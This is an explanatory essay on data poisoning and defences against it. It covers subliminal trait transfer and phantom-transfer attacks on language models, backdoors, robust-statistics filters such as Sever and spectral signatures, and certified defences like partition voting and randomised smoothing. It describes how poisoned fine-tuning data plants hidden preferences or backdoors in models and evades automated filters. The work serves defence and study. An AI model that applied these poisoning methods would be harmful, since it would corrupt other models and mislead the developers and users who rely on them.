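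Anyone who examines the pictures can see a hat, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes training text that has no apparent connection with what the model learns from it. A "student" language model was trained on text written by a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as a preference. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student can acquire the trait even from sequences of numbers, provided that both models began as the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which training on strings of numbers gave a model a positive attitude towards owls.

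*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the condition. The trait slightly changes how often the teacher produces certain numbers, in a way that depends on the details of the teacher's network. A student with the same starting parameters shares those details, so training on numbers with the altered frequencies can give it the same trait. In a different network, the same frequencies need not correspond to that trait.

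A student model can pick up a teacher's trait even when no single sequence looks strange. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect. But to find them, a defender has to compare the teacher with others that have different traits, because reading the sequences isn't enough.

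The evidence is mixed on whether the teacher and student must share a starting point for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two separate model families, and found none in either direction. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked dogs expressed that preference in 5.2 per cent of answers, compared with 10.1 per cent before training. The figures for cats and tigers were also no higher than before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between models with different initial parameters, between models pretrained on different text, and between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which can't have the same initial parameters because they differ in size. A significant effect can still be small, so the results don't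 necessarily contradict each other, but a developer can't rely on a different base model to block every such transfer.

Subliminal learning doesn't require an attacker. A developer's model might accidentally pick up a trait from another model by training on its synthetic text. An attacker who could supply such text could use it as poison that a filter can't recognise by its subject matter.

### Tests on language models

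Draganov and colleagues used this idea to develop an attack that also works between unrelated models, and tested it against data filters. They aimed to make a model favour a chosen person, country or religion after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and short answers. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and another used a language model to judge each example. They also tested filters that had information no real defender would have, such as a judge that received a full description of the attack and its target.

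On four poisoned datasets, none of these filters flagged more than 6 per cent of the examples. They flagged clean examples at a similar rate, 4 per cent for the word-frequency filter and 8 per cent for the judge. Yet both caught every poisoned example from an older backdoor attack. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on poisoned data and asked it to name its favourite things. It named the attacker's target, the United Kingdom, in 50 per cent of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data as a control, 56 per cent after the fully informed judge filtered the data, and 44 per cent after another model paraphrased every answer in the data. Paraphrasing helped more in some other cases. With a smaller model and a different target, it reduced the figure from 78 to 24 per cent.

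These results are limited evidence against outlier removal, because every answer in the main experiments' dataset was poisoned. A filter that looks for a minority unlike the rest had no clean majority to compare it with, whereas at 1 or 3 per cent contamination almost all the data is clean. The tests are stronger evidence that an automated judge can't detect the poison from individual examples. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers could. In smaller experiments with mixed data, they found that the effect depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

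*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a filter designed for collections of captioned images. The filter ranks examples in several ways and searches for patterns that suspicious examples share, so it doesn't rely on each example looking odd by itself. The defender doesn't need to know what fraction of the data is poisoned. In tests on 19 configurations, the filter suppressed a variety of attacks and kept considerably more of the clean data than some competing defences. The paper lists two remaining limits, which are attacks adapted to the filter and the filter's tendency to delete clean examples when there is no poison to find.

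### Where removing outliers helps

A limit on distance is still useful, because without one even a tiny contamination rate can do unlimited damage. In the 10,000-dimensional example, an attacker who could place 1 per cent of the data a million away from the true mean would shift the mean by 10,000. A filter that deletes everything more than 102 from the true mean limits the shift to about 1. For this reason, Koh and colleagues considered the distance filter essential. They also found that none of the earlier attacks they tested could get past their set of filters, so sanitisation can stop an attacker who hasn't planned for it.

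Outlier removal is also well suited to errors that arise independently, such as readings from a faulty sensor. Nobody has coordinated these errors, so they don't tend to cluster or push the model in one direction. Outlier removal works better on tasks where the classes are far apart and few measurements are irrelevant, as with the handwritten 1s and 7s. On these tasks, points that pass the filter can do little harm at a low contamination rate.

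The honest data that outlier removal deletes is mainly rare data. A filter set to delete 5 per cent of each class will do so even if nobody has attacked, and the deleted points are likely to include a genuine lottery message or, in reinforcement learning, an unusual trajectory that earned a high reward. If such cases make up 0.5 per cent of the test set and the model gets all of them wrong as a result, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The developer has to test those cases separately to notice the loss.

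## Filters that come with a worst-case guarantee

Poisoned points that lie in a shared direction raise the variance along that direction, and the farther they move the mean, the more they raise it. High-dimensional robust statistics uses this relation to limit the damage that any set of bad points can do, including sets that nobody has tried.

### How a shift in the mean raises the variance

Suppose that an attacker controls a fraction ε of the points, and that their mean is a distance Δ from the mean of the honest points. They move the overall mean by εΔ. Along the line through the two means, the variance of the combined data is

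(1 − ε) × (honest variance) + ε × (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

In the example with 10,000 measurements per point, ε is 0.01, Δ is 100, the honest variance is 1 and the poisoned points all coincide. The total variance is 0.99 + 0 + 99, or about 100.

To move the mean by s, the attacker needs Δ = s/ε, which makes the last term roughly s²/ε. So if the variance exceeds its normal value by at most λ in every direction, the poison can't have moved the mean by more than about √(ελ). The number of measurements doesn't appear in this limit.

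Statisticians had long known of estimators that could withstand poisoned data in many dimensions, such as a generalisation of the median that John Tukey proposed in 1975, but these were too slow to compute. The fast methods had errors that grew with the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't depend on the dimension, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

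### The filter step by step

In the simplest case, the honest data follows a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction, and the defender wants to find its mean. The filter works as follows:

1. Delete any point so far from the others that honest data would almost never contain it.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which together give the variance in every direction.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
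4. If the difference is within a tolerance of order ε log(1/ε), return the mean of the remaining points and stop.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times more points than a bell curve would produce, and delete the points beyond it.
6. Go back to step 2.

In the running example, step 3 finds the poisoned direction because the variance along it is about 100. Along this direction, the honest points lie about 1 unit from the combined mean, give or take a few units, while the poisoned points lie 99 units from it. A cutoff of 10 therefore removes all the poisoned points and almost no honest ones.

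An attacker who expects this filter would move the poisoned points closer to the honest mean. If they make up 1 per cent of the data and lie two standard deviations from that mean, they shift the mean by 0.02 and raise the variance only to about 1.03, which is within the tolerance. About 2.3 per cent of honest points lie at least that far out on the same side, so the poisoned points aren't unusual even along the direction of the attack.

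Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a limit on how far any attacker can shift the filtered mean. If the contamination rate ε is small enough, each round of the filter either returns an accurate mean or deletes more poisoned points than honest ones. With high probability, the final error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). At a contamination rate of 1 per cent, ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.02, compared with a shift of 1 before filtering. The two-class system that the attacker had made useless would then misclassify about 16 per cent of new points, the same rate as with accurate centres.

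The guarantee holds in the strong contamination model, in which the attacker can also remove honest points. Removing the 1 per cent of points that lie farthest out in one direction moves the mean by 0.027 and leaves no poisoned point to find. The filter can't undo this shift, but the guarantee allows an error of this size.

These figures leave out sampling error, which is about √(d/n) for n points with d measurements each. With a million points in the running example, sampling error is 0.1, five times the error from poisoning, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 million points. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes a method with error on the order of √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε). The defender doesn't have to know ε, as long as it is below about 28 per cent.

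Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) found in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a direct implementation of the original filter often removed no outliers because its cutoffs were too cautious. They tuned the cutoffs so that the filter deleted roughly the expected amount of poison, and tested it with 10 per cent contamination and 100 to 400 measurements per point. Its estimate was almost as accurate as the average of the honest points alone, whereas the errors of simple pruning and of the geometric median, another classical estimator, grew with the number of measurements per point.

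### What the defender must know about honest data

The filter flags a variance of 100 only because the honest data should have a variance of 1. The 2016 paper also shows how to estimate the covariance of the honest data when the defender doesn't know it, but the number of points required grows with d²/ε². With 10,000 measurements per point (d) and 1 per cent contamination (ε), that is a trillion points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

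A weaker assumption is that the honest data has variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the shape of its distribution. The 2017 paper proves that a version of the filter then has error of order σ√ε, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With σ equal to 1 and 1 per cent contamination, the error rises from 0.02 under the stronger assumption to 0.1. Honest data of this kind may include a few points ten standard deviations from the mean, so the filter can't treat every such point as poison.

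Real data often varies far more in some directions than in others. If the variance of the honest data is 100 in even one direction, then σ is 10 and the permitted error is 10 × √0.01 = 1, which is as large as the shift that the unfiltered attack produced in the running example.

The filter can also delete honest data that is rare. In the 2017 paper, the researchers tested it on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which forms a rough map of Europe when projected onto its two main directions of variation. Added noise points destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it, but it also deleted some genuine data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers, although their data would matter to someone studying Turkish ancestry. The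 mathematical guarantee allows these deletions because they hardly affect the overall estimate.

### Sever: filtering gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to extend the filter from estimating a mean to training a model, which is what most developers want to do. Training normally stops when the average gradient over the training set is close to zero. Poisoned points can therefore change where it stops only by changing that average, which the filter can protect.

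Sever trains the model normally and computes each training point's gradient at the final parameters. It subtracts the average gradient from each one and finds the direction in which these centered gradients vary most. A point's score is the square of its centered gradient's component along that direction. Sever deletes high-scoring points, retrains the model and repeats the process.

The proof assumes that the gradients of honest points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, at all parameter settings. Under this assumption, the slope of the true average loss at Sever's final parameters is at most of order σ√ε, however many parameters the model has. If the loss is convex, a small slope means the loss is close to its minimum. In a neural network, the slope can be small even at a poor solution, so the guarantee is much weaker evidence that the network performs well.

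One test of Sever used the Enron spam data and attacks generated by the method that Koh and colleagues designed to get past ordinary filters. The training set had 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each. Without poison, the classifier's error was 3 per cent. With 1 per cent poison, the worst of 96 attacks raised the error to 7.3 per cent under Sever, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent under the other defences. On a regression task in drug design, 10 per cent poison raised the mean squared error from 1.23 to 1.42 under Sever and to between 1.51 and 2.33 under the alternatives.

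With 3 per cent poison in the spam data, the worst attack raised Sever's error to 13.5 per cent. Sever missed some poisoned emails because the model classified them correctly in the early rounds, so their gradients were zero. After Sever deleted other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify the ones it had missed, which made them detectable. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4 per cent on the six attacks that Sever had handled poorly.

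The researchers chose this third round after seeing the attacks succeed, which a real defender may not be able to do. Their experiments also used a simpler procedure than their proof, deleting a fixed fraction of points for a fixed number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover what they tested. The results are still good evidence that the idea works on linear models.

### Backdoors within the permitted error

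Even a perfect guarantee about average loss would not rule out a backdoor. If honest mail never contains the trigger, a backdoored spam filter can have the same average loss on honest mail as a clean one.

Backdoors can also get past a gradient filter in practice. A network that has learned the backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are probably small. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried several robust training methods of this type in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found that the methods couldn't reliably detect the poisoned examples.

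Tran and colleagues instead applied the variance test to a network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each input. A trigger may be only one pixel, too small to noticeably affect the variance of the raw images. But if the trigger determines the label, training tends to amplify its effect on the internal features, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

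The method trains a network on all the data. Within each labelled class, it then finds the direction in which the features vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class mean along that direction. It deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added, and trains a new network on the rest.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. Before filtering, the network assigned 74 to 99.9 per cent of triggered images to the attacker's class in the 16 main tests. After filtering and retraining, this share was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. In nine tests, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but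 the attack success rate still fell from 74 to 2 per cent. The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class to make the honest images more varied.

This protection requires deleting clean data. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned images deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, because any class might be the poisoned one. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are therefore clean. Overall accuracy didn't fall on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't show how the network performs on unusual images.

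Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if the squared distance between the means of the poisoned and honest features is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group. The means must therefore be about 7.7σ apart at 10 per cent poison and 24.5σ apart at 1 per cent. Unlike the guarantee for estimating a mean, this result assumes something about the attack, so it doesn't cover every attacker.

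Researchers soon found an attack that didn't meet the condition. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had features close to those of honest images. The researchers specified which class contained the poison and let the spectral method flag 135 images, though only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair. Khaddaj and colleagues' 2023 comparison also included backdoors that the method failed to remove.

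### Recent tests on code and language models

Later work applies the same ideas to code and language models, where the features are more varied. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tests spectral signatures on models that turn written instructions into code, and warns that a backdoor's effect on the features may not concentrate along a single direction. If the effect spreads over ten directions, the variance increases less in each, and variation in the clean data can hide it more easily. A filter has little room to miss poison, because every attack configuration in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reached a success rate of 100 per cent, even with 1 per cent poison.

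*GradSentry* (2026) uses a different spectral test to filter data for fine-tuning language models. It computes a gradient matrix for each training example and measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across the matrix's directions. Poisoned examples had a more even spread than clean ones across several datasets and types of attack, so the method deletes examples whose spread is above a threshold. It doesn't compare every pair of examples, but computing a separate gradient for each one can take a lot of memory. The evidence comes only from experiments on supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't rule out an attacker who designs poisoned examples with ordinary gradients.

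The original method is still used as one part of larger defences. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is designed for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It runs the spectral test on each participant's data to select suspicious examples for a further cleaning stage.

### When most of the data is untrusted

All of these filters require that less than half the data be poisoned. If only half the data is honest, an attacker can make the other half a copy of it shifted to a different mean, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a defender can still learn in this situation, where a fraction α of the data is honest and no assumptions are made about the rest.

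Their first answer is to return a short list of candidate means instead of a single estimate. If only 10 per cent of the data is honest (α = 0.1), the attacker has enough points to make nine false copies of the honest data, so the defender might need a list of ten means. Spreading the poisoned points more thinly would create fewer convincing alternatives. Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that produces a short list with at least one mean accurate to within about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 3.2σ when α is 10 per cent.

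Trusted data, a small set of points that the developer has checked, can then identify the right candidate. Suppose one candidate is exactly right and another is 10 standard deviations away. A single trusted point, projected onto the line between them, falls closer to the wrong candidate only about one time in 3.5 million. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of trusted points proportional to log m, so a handful is enough for a list of ten. By contrast, estimating the mean to within 3.2 standard deviations from trusted data alone would take about 1,000 points if each point had 10,000 measurements.

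An error of 3.2σ is too large for many purposes. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer if the honest data follows a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. For one candidate to be within η of the true mean, the list needs exp(log²(1/α)/η²) candidates, up to a constant in the exponent. Neither this number nor the number of trusted points needed to choose among the candidates depends on the dimension.

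If a quarter of the data is honest, η is 0.5 and the unknown constants are set to 1, the list has about 2,200 candidates and roughly 31 trusted points are needed. In 10,000 dimensions, trusted data alone would require 40,000 points. But the number of untrusted points required grows exponentially with the length of the list, and under the same assumptions it is about 10⁹⁴⁷. The result shows what is possible in principle but isn't yet a usable defence for data like this.

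A small trusted set also gives little protection against errors on rare cases. If a kind of message makes up 0.5 per cent of honest mail, a random set of 31 trusted messages has only a 14 per cent chance of containing one, so a candidate classifier that gets every such message wrong would usually pass the check. To catch it, the developer would have to add rare cases to the trusted set deliberately, which requires knowing which kinds to include.

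## Bounding the influence of each training point

A filter protects a system by deleting points, so it depends on a measurable difference between poisoned and honest data. A defender can instead train the system so that no single point can change it much. This limit applies to every point, so the defender doesn't have to identify which ones are poisoned.

### Estimates and bounds

The influence of a training point is how much the trained system changes when someone adds, removes or replaces that point. The direct way to measure it is to leave the point out, retrain and compare the results. Suppose a shop predicts a product's next rating by averaging 100 past ratings, of which 99 are 4 and one is 1. The prediction is 3.97. Without the low rating it would be 4, so that rating's influence is 0.03.

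Leaving out each point in turn takes one training run per point. Influence functions avoid this by using the slope and curvature of the loss at the final parameters to estimate how far the parameters would move without a given point. For the shop's average, the estimate is 0.0297, very close to the true figure. But Sosnin and colleagues warn that these estimates can be inaccurate when the loss isn't convex, as in neural networks.

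Even exact measurements of each point's influence can miss an attack. Suppose a filter classifies one kind of message by majority vote, and the training set has five honest labels of "legitimate" and seven planted labels of "spam". Leaving out any one of the twelve points doesn't change the result, so each planted point has no influence by this measure, although the seven together reversed the prediction.

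A certificate is a bound, so it must hold for every set of changes within the poison budget, including the addition of unseen points. Estimating the influence of points already in the dataset can't guarantee this, so the proof has to rely on how the training procedure works. Suppose a defender proves that making at most 34 changes to the training data they have can't alter a prediction. If an attacker made at most 34 changes, undoing them wouldn't alter the prediction, so training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

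A certified answer may still be wrong, because systems trained on clean data also make mistakes. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and with a certificate against a given number of changes to the training data.

### Partition voting

The simplest way to limit a point's influence is to let it affect only one model out of many. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

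1. Compute a hash of each training point, meaning a number that depends only on the point's content, and use it to assign the point to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. For each new input, return the answer that the most models give.

Adding or deleting a point doesn't move any other point to a different part. It changes one part, and therefore at most one vote.

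Suppose 160 of 250 models classify a message as legitimate and 90 classify it as spam. In the worst case, each change to the data turns one vote from "legitimate" to "spam" and narrows the gap by two. After 34 changes the vote is 126 to 124, so no 34 insertions or deletions can change the answer. A 35th makes it 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle a tie in favour of the lower number, so the answer stays the same after the 35th change only if "legitimate" has the lower number. A replacement counts as two changes, which may fall in different parts of the data, so the 34 changes cover 17 replacements.

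The same reasoning applies to a message that contains a backdoor trigger, because the defender can count the votes on that message too. The certificate guarantees that the answer matches what models trained on clean data would have given, so it doesn't help with natural triggers such as the tennis ball, which work on a clean model.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour images (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

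| Training set | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 56% | 4 |

With k models, a certificate can cover at most about k/2 changes, so large certificates require many models, each of which learns from less data. The 3,000 models trained on digits had about 20 images each and were individually right only half the time, but their vote was right 93 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the vote of 50 models with 1,000 images each was right only 70 per cent of the time. The single networks that Tran and colleagues trained on it, with a different design, reached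 92 to 93 per cent.

Training the 3,000 digit models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, based on Levine and Feizi's time per model, and the 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes. Every prediction then requires running all the models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says that voting schemes may require thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

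On a larger dataset, the shortage of data per network was a bigger problem than computing time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network labelled 52.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly, three networks voting together labelled 35.9 per cent correctly, and sixteen labelled 18.3 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell because each of the sixteen networks had about 80 photographs per class to learn from, compared with about 1,280 for the single network. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, so training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. Classifying the 50,000 test photographs took 78 seconds with sixteen networks and 14 seconds with one.

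The loss was smaller on easier tasks. When a model could name 100 candidate classes and only one had to be right, the score fell from 97 to 83 per cent with sixteen models. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest setting the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If a model needs 10,000 examples, a million examples support about 100 models, which can certify a prediction against at most about 50 changes to the dataset.

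Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, with 89 per cent accuracy when no labels were flipped. On the easy task of separating 1s from 7s, a specialised version certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007.

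### Refinements of the vote

Finite aggregation gives a slightly larger certificate by letting each point influence several models. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, divide the data into kd small parts and give each part to d of kd models. Each model still learns from about 1/k of the data, and each point still affects 1/k of the votes. The certificate is larger because the defender knows which models a point could influence and how those models currently vote.

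Suppose a point can reach 32 models. Under the simpler count, an attacker might turn all 32 votes and narrow the gap by 64. But if 24 of those models support the winning answer and the other eight already support the attacker's, the attacker can turn only 24 votes and narrow the gap by 48. To stay safe, the certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the parts where doing so would narrow the gap most.

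The gains were modest. With k = 50 and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent, while accuracy without poison stayed at 70 per cent. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on digits and 4.8 on traffic signs. The defender has to train d times as many models, which for CIFAR-10 means 1,600 instead of 50.

Both versions assume that a single poisoned point can change the vote of any model trained on it, which is probably far too pessimistic for most models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with a certificate for each model. If every model in the 160-to-90 vote could withstand four flipped labels, an attacker would have to flip five labels to change each vote, and at least 175 to force a tie. The paper reports that using these per-model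 certificates greatly improves the certificates of ensembles with few models, and it questions the emphasis on very large ensembles. Its exact certificates rely on a mathematical equivalence that holds for infinitely wide networks, so they are less certain for real ones.

Other researchers split the data by time of collection instead of by hash. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture about the limits of all defences is true and the models use their data as efficiently as possible.

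### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It requires random training, and it limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. For a privacy parameter ε′, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one point, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε′ × P(training on D gives a model in S)

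The usual method clips each point's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise to every step. In the earlier example with one parameter, a label of −20 pushed the parameter from 1.8 to −2.92. If the defender had clipped gradients at 20, the parameter would have moved only to 0.8 before noise was added.

Applying the inequality once for each changed point gives a guarantee against poisoning. If an attacker changes m points, the probability of any outcome grows by a factor of at most e^(mε′). With ε′ = 0.1, this bound is about 2.7 for 10 points and 22,000 for 100.

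Suppose that training on clean data produces a filter that blocks a rival's bid with probability 0.001. Ten poisoned points can raise this probability to at most 0.0027. For 100 points the formula gives a limit of 22, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. In this example, the limit stays below 1 only for up to 69 poisoned points.

The defender can also certify a single prediction. Suppose models trained with different random noise call a message legitimate 95 per cent of the time and spam 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who changes m training points can at most divide the 95 per cent by e^(mε′) and multiply the 5 per cent by the same factor. With ε′ = 0.1, "legitimate" remains the more frequent answer for up to 14 changed points. The defender has to train many models to estimate these frequencies, whereas private training alone produces only one.

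Practical methods usually satisfy a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The added term also grows with the number of poisoned points. If δ is one in 100,000 and ε′ is 0.1, the term is about 0.00016 for 10 points but more than 2 for 100.

A smaller ε′ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. Sosnin and colleagues note that private training can also introduce harmful biases, such as discriminatory effects. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, write that related work has moved from guarantees about overall accuracy to ones about single predictions. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes the protection from differential privacy as statistical and limited to some poisoning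 settings.

### Randomised smoothing over training sets

Randomised smoothing also uses randomness, but in the training data rather than the training algorithm. The defender makes many random versions of the dataset, trains a model on each and returns the most common prediction. A version might contain a random sample of the points, noisy copies of their inputs, or randomly flipped labels.

The simplest certificate comes from training models on random samples. Suppose the defender trains each model on 500 points drawn with replacement from a dataset of 50,000, and an attacker has replaced 10 of the 50,000. About 90.5 per cent of samples contain none of the replaced points, and the models trained on those samples are the same as without the attack. The attack can therefore change the frequency of any answer by at most 9.5 percentage points. If 70 per cent of the models give one answer and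 20 per cent give the next most common, the attack cannot change which answer is most common. The same calculation shows that this holds for up to 28 replaced points.

This calculation treats every altered point as a completely new one. If the attacker can alter each image only slightly, random noise can hide most of the difference. Suppose the distributions of a noisy copy of an altured image and a noisy copy of the original differ by 0.2 in total variation distance. A sample of 500 contains 0.1 altered images on average, so the attack can change the frequencies by at most about 2 percentage points. The same 50-point lead then withstands 124 altered images.

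Rose and Oprea generalise this calculation. Their attacker model separately limits how many examples the attacker can alter and how much each input, each label and the test input can change. Changes to the test input cover backdoor triggers. They group the random samples by how many altered examples they contain, limit the difference within each group and combine the results. The method reproduces several earlier certificates and gives the first ones for samples with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise when the attacker can move each input only a limited distance.

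Earlier certificates based on smoothing were small. Levine and Feizi describe a method that adds Gaussian noise to all 13,007 training images of two digits. Its largest reported certificate covered a total change of 2 pixels, measured as a distance across the whole training set of about 10 million pixels. Another method randomly flips labels and applies only to linear classifiers, for which the defender can calculate the average answer without training thousands of models. On all ten digits, it had an accuracy of less than 60 per cent and couldn't certify most test images against 200 flipped labels.

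In most other cases the defender has to estimate the frequencies from a limited number of trained models, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. With this chance capped at 0.1 per cent, methods based on random samples certified less than 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisoned points and less than 25 per cent against 20. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with 46 and 34 per cent for partition voting, whose certificates have no such chance of error. They add that the methods assume somewhat different attackers, and that the chance of at least one false certificate grows as a deployed system makes more predictions.

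### Bounds on an ordinary training run

Voting and smoothing change how the defender trains the system. Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026; preprint 2025) analyses a training run that stays close to an ordinary one. At every step, it computes lower and upper limits for each parameter that together contain every model an attacker within the budget could have produced. If all models within the final limits give the same answer to an input, that answer is certified.

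Suppose the defender trains the one-parameter model w·x on 100 examples that all have x = 2. Each step uses all the examples, with a step size of 0.05, and the defender clips each example's slope to between −20 and 20. An attacker who replaces one example can change the average slope by at most 0.4, so after the first step w is within 0.02 of the value it would have had on clean data.

At the second step, the slopes of the honest examples depend on w. If w is too high, their slopes are higher too, which pulls w back towards its clean value. The true error after two steps is therefore at most about 0.032. But the fastest version of the method computes the limits for w and for the slopes separately, so its limit of 0.048 allows for the highest w occurring together with the lowest slope. After ten steps, the true error is at most about 0.05, but the computed limit is about 1.4.

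Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Sosnin and colleagues compared methods on a classifier with 10 parameters and 128 training points, of which an attacker could mislabel one. The fast method took 2 seconds and gave parameter ranges with a combined width of 340. Optimising over the whole training run reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. Training with the fast method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the guarantees are often useful only with large batches or short training.

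The largest tests used networks that had already been trained on trusted data and were being adapted to new data. In one, a small image classifier learned to recognise an additional eye disease from retinal scans, and only its last layer could change. Each batch contained 3,000 scans of the new disease, and attackers would have had to mislabel at least 600 of them before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the classifier's accuracy before adaptation. In another, a steering system for self-driving cars, the convolutional layers that process the image stayed fixed and the certificate covered changes to the last few layers.

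On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the fast method produced certificates in seconds. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that 3,000 voting models take about 20 hours, which is longer than Levine and Feizi's own timings imply. The voting models still gave stronger guarantees in every case Sosnin and colleagues compared.

In separate work from 2026, Sosnin and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to calculate the exact worst case. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage. When the damage from the best attack found so far equals the limit, that attack is the worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

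These tests used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. With 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are 75 million possible sets of five flipped labels and 1.2 billion sets of six. The faster methods certified nothing on these small datasets, so even a limited exact result gives the defender new information. Like a certificate from Abstract Gradient Training, the exact result applies to one training run, with fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of examples.

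### The distance from a current language model

The largest dataset in these certified tests is Wang and Feizi's, with 1.28 million photographs. Their four-model version used standard ResNet-50 networks, each with about 25 million parameters. It classified 32 per cent of test photographs correctly and could certify predictions against at most two changes. The language model in NIST's example has 520 billion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as one of these networks.

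The nearest certificates in kind are for models that write text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply partition voting to the data for fine-tuning and preference training, with the models voting on each token. A classifier's certificate can't simply be repeated for every token, because one changed token changes the text from which the models predict all the later ones. (Policies in reinforcement learning have a similar problem, because one changed action leads to different later states.)

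Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means no token changes. Validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful token or phrase, even if the wording changes in other ways. Suppose 250 models cast 100 votes for the best token, 90 for the second and 10 for a harmful one, with the remaining 50 spread thinly across other tokens. An attacker can put the second token ahead by changing six votes, but has to change 58 to put the harmful token ahead of both.

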